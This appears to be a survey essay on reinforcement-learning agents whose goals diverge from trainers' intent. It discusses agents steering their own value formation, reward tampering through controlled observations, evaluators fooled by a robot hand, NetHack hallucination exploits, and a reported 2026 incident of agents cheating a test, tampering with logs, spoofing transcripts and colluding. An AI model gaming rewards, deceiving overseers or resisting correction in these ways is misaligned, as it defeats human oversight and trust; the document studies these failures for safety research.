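In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to move through small mazes toward an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They first trained twelve agents on one object each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which produced another 96 agents with different training histories. Each stage lasted three million steps.

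Each test maze contained two objects, and the agent could go to either. Brown and Young used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and let each agent try each pair 100 times. Training had not specified how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so they might have chosen erratically.

Instead, their choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object $A$ a score $s_A$ for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

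$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No scores would fit an agent that preferred $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

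Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred other crosses to other red objects, although its reward had never distinguished being a cross from being red. Among goals that fit the training equally well, a network may favour the one whose features it learns most easily, which the theorem about proxies does not cover.

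Agents also kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the new feature less, than an agent trained only on the second goal. For example, training on a red diamond before a red cross made an agent value red more and crosses much less.

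Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal object's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on the first goal, a red diamond, gives red and diamond values of 0.5 each. The red cross then starts at 0.5 because it is red, and training splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross.

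| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

In both two-stage sequences, the agent ends up slightly preferring its first goal to its latest one. The two objects never appear together in the second stage, so the agent can earn full reward without giving up the first goal. A maze that contained both objects but rewarded only the second would be a distinguishing situation.

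Order had a strong effect only when the two goals shared a feature. Across all the agents, including some that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze, the full model predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right 87.1% of the time, and a version that used only the last stage was right 77.3% of the time. The full set of stages an agent trained on therefore mattered much more than their order. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one kind of maze and a single training run for each history, so the size of these effects in other settings is uncertain.

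An agent that gathers its own experience influences both what it encounters and in what order. Suppose an agent comes across red diamonds first, learns to seek them, and can then move freely. It will probably go where there are more diamonds, so it may encounter crosses late or never. A small accident at the start could therefore lead to a lasting difference between two agents with the same design and reward. This is again an inference, because Brown and Young fixed every sequence in advance. A passive learner trained on the active agent's sequence might well end up with the same goals.

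### Seeking and avoiding experiences that change values

An agent that understood this process could use it deliberately. The idea comes up in discussions of *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values. The theory treats values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person will then be more inclined to seek the friend's company in similar situations.

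If reward strengthens only the thoughts and actions that came before it, an agent's values depend on which rewards it encounters. Its present values affect where it goes, so they also affect its later values. Someone who cares about their work and family may refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect the reward would make them care about the drug instead. Similarly, an AI agent that could foresee how training would change it might avoid some experiences and seek out others that strengthen its present goals.

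The mouse with two doors protects its proxy goal only by accident, because it avoids the right door simply for earning little there. The agent in this argument avoids an experience that would earn it a great deal, because it predicts how the experience would affect its values. To make that prediction, it needs a fairly good model of its own learning.

One objection is that training might produce an agent that aims at reward itself, and such an agent would have no reason to turn down the drug. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that even a simple training method, which only strengthens rewarded actions, could produce a network that internally runs its own reward-seeking learning process. Turner has argued that trained agents generally don't aim at reward, but the training method alone doesn't settle whether a particular agent will.

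*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) raises another objection, about how values form. It finds that the theory fits conditioning, in which animals learn to associate a situation with a reward, but leaves out top-down influences that may make the learning of values less dependent on the immediate context. In an example from slides by de Font Reaulx, a person wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less, without receiving any new reward. If reading can change values directly, an agent can also shape its values by choosing what to read. A passive learner's values could change in the same way when someone else chooses the text.

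Avoiding tempting experiences may also be unnecessary. *peligrietzer's shortform* discusses trying ketamine before studying mathematics. Even if this were highly rewarding, one reward would create only a weak new inclination. The person would also learn the habit's consequences, and stronger values opposed to them could stop it from growing. An agent could then explore quite freely without its values drifting far. This argument assumes that each reward has a small effect. It is weaker for an experience that changes an agent a great deal at once, or for a long series of small changes that no existing value opposes.

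*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns of a related problem. An agent that learns its reward function from people while it acts could manipulate the learning process, because their feedback becomes something for it to optimise. Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know whether the household wants the attic cleaned, and it can ask either of two people. If it expects the first to say yes and the second to say no, and the job is easier without the attic, it might ask the second and then faithfully pursue a goal it had helped to choose.

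These arguments describe what a capable agent might have reason to do, not what agents have done. The human examples come mostly from intuition.

### Testing whether control changes goals

No published yoked experiment appears to measure goals. The paired Atari networks showed that a passive learner can play much worse than its active partner, but not that it was pursuing a different goal. Brown and Young measured goals, but none of their agents chose its own training sequence. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* compared two ways of collecting data for agents that started with the same internal representations. With one, the agent always pursued a single goal, and with the other, it picked a new goal for each episode. The paper examined how the representations developed and whether they encouraged exploration, not which goals the agents would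 choose when goals conflicted.

The mazes with two objects could be used for such an experiment. At the start of each game, an active agent would choose whether to enter a maze with diamonds or one with crosses. A passive agent with different starting weights would train on the active agent's recorded games, in the same order. Both agents would then face the same pairs of objects.

The passive agent would also have to navigate well, or the test couldn't distinguish its goals from its lack of skill. Training it to copy its partner's final policy would probably help, but would also pass on the partner's goals. It would be better to let both agents practise navigation beforehand in mazes without any of the test objects.

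Researchers would also need several active agents with different starting weights, each trained on experience it gathered itself. Differences among their goals would reflect both their starting weights and their experience. Training passive agents with the same sets of starting weights on a single recording would show how much goals vary when experience is equal. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would then need to pair each active agent with a passive one that has the same starting weights and trains on a recording of the active agent's experience. The pair would learn identical goals if their updates were identical, so their training would still have to differ in some way. For example, only the active agent's rewards might depend on its choices.

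## Rewards computed from observations the agent controls

The simulated mice earned their reward for reaching the cheese, and the simulator computed that reward from the cheese's actual location. Outside a simulation, trainers usually have to compute the reward from sensor readings. If the agent controls the sensor, it can raise its reward without producing the outcome its trainers want. This is a kind of reward misspecification. Unlike a wrong goal learned from a correct reward, it doesn't go away when the agent gets better at earning the reward.

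### The robot that looks away

Suppose a cleaning robot faces a dirty floor. It has ten steps and earns one point for each step in which its camera shows no dirt. Cleaning the floor takes four steps, so the robot earns six points, while turning the camera to the wall takes one step and earns nine.

| What the robot does | Points | Steps with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 6 | 6 |
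| Turns the camera to the wall | 9 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the camera can't turn, the second option disappears and only cleaning pays. Let $s$ be the state of the room and $c$ the direction of the camera. The observation is $g(s,c)$, and the reward is

$$r=f\big(g(s,c)\big)$$

When $c$ is fixed, the robot can change its reward only by changing the room, but a robot with a movable camera can change $c$ instead, which often takes fewer steps. For a single mess, looking away earns only 3 more points than cleaning, however long the robot runs afterwards. But if a new mess appears every ten steps, a robot that cleans earns 600 points over 1,000 steps, while one that looks away earns 999.

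The robot can fail in this way only if it chooses its observations and has a stake in them, but meeting both conditions doesn't always lead to failure. The Berkeley camera network meets both but gains nothing by looking away, because its reward depends on predicting a human demonstrator's movements, and turning the camera doesn't change those movements.

A passive learner might never discover the trick. If people steer the robot through many cleaning jobs with its camera on the floor, a network that copies their commands will clean and earn 6 points without learning that 9 are available. A network that estimates the value of each action from the recorded points won't learn this either. It may give turning the camera a high value by chance, as the passive Atari network overrated some of its moves, but the recorded points wouldn't support that estimate.

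Other recordings would show that turning the camera hides the dirt. If some operators turned the camera to the wall between jobs, and the log includes their commands, a learner could build a world model that predicts dirt-free frames after a turn. A planner using this model to maximise points would then turn the camera. A network trained to copy a robot that already looks away would also learn to look away.

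The cleaning recordings also contain no situations that would distinguish the goal of a clean floor from the goal of a camera image without dirt, because in all of them the camera shows no dirt exactly when the floor is clean. Good behaviour in similar jobs therefore can't show which goal the network has.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general version of this problem. Its *delusion box* is anything that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program $d$ that turns the real observation $o^e$ into the one the agent receives, $o=d(o^e)$.

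Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, each with access to a box that can change what the agent observes. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest reward. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would set the box to show the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its input correctly would set it to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because the box would hide things the agent could learn.

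The reward-maximising agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per step without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an agent that would otherwise average 0.6, this is about 71%. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) points out that an agent can raise this probability by exploring, and that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

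*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the *inner reward* $\check r$, which reflects the real situation, from the *observed reward* $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is the distortion in state $s$. When the cleaning robot faces the wall, $d_s$ returns 1 whether the floor is clean or dirty. The agent receives only $r$, so it can't detect the distortion from the reward alone.

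Once the robot has turned its camera away, it loses points only if someone turns the camera back, so it has a reason to prevent people from doing that. Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about agents whose program the environment can rewrite. Under certain conditions, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program unchanged.

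Seeking knowledge is not a general solution, because a robot that only wants to learn has no particular reason to clean. Curiosity rewards can also fail. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes an agent that was supposed to progress through a Pokémon game. The agent was rewarded for unfamiliar sights and ended up earning that reward from flowers.

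### Hallucinating the goal

The video game NetHack provided a real delusion box in *Motif* (2023). An agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the game's dungeon. The agent earned a reward of 50 when the Oracle appeared next to it, and smaller rewards for game messages that a language model had judged to be signs of progress.

The agent succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it could kill and eat a monster called a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Other monsters then looked different to it, and it stayed near one without attacking until that monster looked like the Oracle, which the program that checked for success counted as a success.

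An agent given the same reward for finding the Oracle, but not the smaller rewards, never discovered the trick. The smaller rewards seem to have made the agent good enough at surviving to find it. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model without changing the meaning much, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle. Every version had the flaw, but whether an agent exploited it depended on what it learned to do first. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward that worked with weaker agents may still have flaws that better explorers will find.

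### Fooling the person who judges

Sometimes the reward depends on what a person sees. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents without giving them a reward function. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that explained these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

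The method failed when a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in front of the object, where it appeared on camera to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The hand did not control the single angle from which they saw the scene, but it changed the picture by moving itself. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

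### When a helpful assistant hides information

The hand earned its reward by misleading people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have reason to limit what the person sees. In an *assistance game*, the person and the assistant receive the same reward for what actually happens, but only the person knows exactly what that reward is. *Partially observable* means each may see only part of the situation.

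An assistant's action interferes with a person's observations if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. This differs from turning the robot's camera, which changes the robot's own observations. Interference need not create false beliefs, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can take it into account and will be less certain but not systematically wrong.

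Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to interfere with what a person observes if it has no information that the person lacks and the person acts optimally. In one example, an assistant installs software that has a 50% chance of working. The person decides whether to run an experiment that gives a reward of 1 if the software works and -2 if it doesn't. Without a message about the result, the expected reward from running the experiment is $0.5\times1-0.5\times2=-0.5$, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a message, the person runs it only when the software works, for an average reward of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on the messages, including error messages. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training on human feedback can instead reward a system for hiding errors.

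They found three situations in which interference can help the person.

The first reason for hiding arises when the assistant knows something it can't tell the person. Suppose a person wants to install one of four versions of a program, and only the assistant knows that just one is compatible with the other software. A person picking at random has a 25% chance of success, which rises to 100% if the assistant hides the other three versions. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide them if it can tell the person which version works. Hiding versions also gives information to someone who knows the assistant's policy, because they can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible.

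In the second, the assistant needs to learn what the person wants. The person cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both available computers are built for ordinary processors, the person's choice reveals only their brand preference. The assistant can learn the more important preference by making one of the computers look like it is built for graphics chips. It doesn't need to do this if the person can state the preference directly. In principle, the two could also agree on a code in which choosing the first computer means "graphics", but people are unlikely to choose a computer they like less just to send a message.

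The third reason is that people make mistakes, especially when two options are close in value. Emmons and colleagues assume that a person chooses the better of two options with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses. In their example, one setting of a computer command is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the person expects it to be worth 4. With $\beta=1$, the person earns an average of 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. The manual makes the person slightly more reliable when 7 is at stake but much less reliable when only 1 is. Better communication would not remove this incentive, because the assistant has no secret to share, but a person who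 always chose the better option would do equally well with either text.

In a simulation, an assistant could hide some of five products from a person who was about to choose one. When the person chose almost at random, hiding four was best, which left them no choice. The more reliably the person chose, the more they lost when products were hidden. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the reward.

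These results concern assistants that share the person's goals and behave optimally, which is not true of current systems. But the results make it harder to interpret an assistant's hiding information as a sign of bad intentions. Emmons and colleagues point out that assistants already search the web and show people only a summary. Such an assistant chooses both what it reads and what the person reads, and leaving out a page could help or mislead the person.

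### Rewards learned from a fixed record

Keeping the learner away from the sensor doesn't guarantee a good reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict which of two recorded attempts at a task was better. The networks received 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers then trained robots to maximise the learned rewards.

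| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward scored this above successful reaching, so the robot was maximising its reward competently.

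The feeding task shows how a learned reward can pass its test and still be wrong. Let $x$ be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward should be something like $-|x|$, but the network learned something closer to $-x$. The two are equal in front of the face, where the spoon stayed in nearly all the recordings. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, $-|x|$ is $-10$ but $-x$ is $+10$, so the robot could increase its learned reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

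This resembles the imitator that braked for a dashboard light, but here the reward depends on the wrong feature. The reward network learned passively, but the robot trained on its output was active and could reach situations that the recordings didn't cover. A robot that only copied the best recordings would have had much less opportunity to exploit the error.

The learned reward also depended on what the reward network could observe. In another version of the feeding task, neither the network nor the robot received the food's location. Robots trained on the learned reward brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. Robots trained on the true reward, also without the food's location, succeeded 99% of the time. This suggests that the network needed the location to learn what counted as feeding, even though the robot could do the task without it.

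Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robots for entering situations unlike the recorded ones. The robots exploited the penalty too, and did even worse.

### Choosing which recordings to ask about

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether a learner can avoid such errors by choosing its questions. They built six small grid tasks called Confusing Minigrid. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In most recordings, the agent goes to the goal and stops, so calm water usually indicates success. A reward network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

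The standard method learned from randomly chosen pairs of recordings. Two existing active methods chose the pairs whose comparisons were expected to reveal the most about the reward. Chen and colleagues' method chose single recordings in a similar way, but asked enough questions to place each one in a ranked list. If recording A is better than B and B is better than C, the learner can infer that A is better than C without asking. Placing a recording in a list of 30 takes about five questions and can provide up to 30 comparisons.

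The table shows the average true reward that agents earned after training on each learned reward. All methods had the same number of questions.

| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | Volume removal | Active choice with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 7.33 | 14.66 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 4.06 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 9.75 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal in new places | 3.51 | 3.60 | 4.66 | 7.21 |
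| Fetching a key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 10.80 | 11.52 |
| Going to a door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.67 |

The two existing active methods were often statistically indistinguishable from random pairs. The new method did better on most tasks, but each result comes from only five runs. On the Lava task, the difference between 17.65 and 8.70 has a p-value of 0.08, so it could be due to chance.

A further test with 25 runs per version helps separate the effect of actively choosing recordings from the effect of ranking them. The full method failed in two runs, ranking randomly chosen recordings failed in four, and active choice without ranking failed in six, as did random pairs. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that active choice helps by itself. With ten times as many passively collected comparisons, the standard method became about as consistent as the new one.

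All these learners chose from a fixed set of recordings, of which at most 10% had low rewards. Asking about two successful runs can't show whether the water or the goal matters. A learner that controlled the agent could stop in the middle of the room and ask whether that was good. This would be an intervention on the water, and a single answer might show which one matters, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

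### Agents that investigate their scoring

An agent that doesn't know exactly how its reward works has a reason to find out. A robot might discover by accident that looking at the wall earns points, but an agent that can read the scoring program could learn this without looking at the wall first.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated. According to Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive was apparently to learn how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into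 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

The agents chose observations to learn about their own scores. They also affected what others could observe. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can behave this way without anyone asking them to. It doesn't show that learning from self-chosen observations caused the behavior, because no one compared these agents with similar ones trained only on other agents' records.

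An agent's wish to know how it is scored can also be useful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests training agents that see their reward only some of the time and can ask to see it when doing so would teach them the most. The trainers would then know what the agent had asked and could control the answer, unlike with the agents that investigated their scoring program.

### Rewarding the inferred state

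Hibbard's remedy is to compute the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it sees. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then uses the model to estimate the hidden state. If $h$ is its history of actions and observations, and $z$ is a possible history of the world, the reward is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

A cleaning robot that knows it has just turned its camera has no reason to believe the dirt is gone. If it thinks there is a 5% chance the floor is clean, it expects 0.05 points per step, or 0.45 over nine steps, much less than the 6 it can earn by cleaning.

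This works only if the robot knows what actions it took. A model learned from the pictures without the motor commands might represent the dirt as gone. Hibbard therefore requires the agent to learn its model from both actions and observations. He compares this with caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He judges their happiness from what he believes about them, so he does not want to be deceived about it.

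Designers would still have to describe "dirt" and "floor" in a way that matches something in the learned model, which is the problem of ontology identification again. Hibbard expects this to be possible for agents in the physical world but not in every conceivable environment, and he supports his proposal with two simple examples instead of a general proof. A learned model can also be wrong about some situations, and training may lead the agent into them, as it did with Tien and colleagues' learned rewards. If the model wrongly predicts that dirt pushed under a rug disappears, the robot will earn points for pushing it there.

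A simpler version of this remedy worked in NetHack. The researchers changed the check to count finding the Oracle only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often than before. But the researchers could add this condition only because they had already found the trick and the game recorded whether the agent was hallucinating.

### Sensors the agent cannot move

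Fixing the camera in place removes the cleaning robot's easiest way to cheat, but the robot can still hide clutter in the wrong cupboard or under a table, an example that Dharna and colleagues also give. The simulated hand likewise fooled people who watched from a fixed viewpoint.

In 2002, researchers used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The circuit could affect what the measuring equipment recorded without controlling the equipment itself.

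A fixed camera also removes the benefits of choosing where to look, which were large for some robots. A compromise would be to give the robot a movable camera for its work and compute the reward from separate cameras on the ceiling. The robot could then look wherever it needed to without directly changing its score. It could still hide dirt from the ceiling cameras, so someone would have to check under the furniture occasionally.

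### Asking about the agent's current behaviour

People can also keep correcting a learned reward as the agent's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all the human choices between clips at the start, the agents sometimes behaved oddly, such as by playing endless volleys in Pong. Asking about newer clips lets people judge behaviour that didn't exist when training began and correct the reward network's own errors.

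In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues found that updating the reward using the robot's new behavior was not enough. In each round, they took ten new attempts from the latest robot policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward network still predicted comparisons well, but the robot still performed badly.

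Another risk is that an agent that chooses its own questions and can predict the answers will ask the ones that lead to an easier goal, as when the cleaning robot asks whichever person is likely to excuse it from the attic. Trainers could avoid this by choosing the questions themselves or by using a rule that favours questions with uncertain answers and ignores how easy the resulting goal would be.

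The person's answers also depend on what they can see. The simulated hand was still receiving human feedback when it learned to block the camera's view. If asked about more clips from the same angle, the person would probably have kept approving the same trick, whereas a second camera or the white lines would let them see that the hand was empty.
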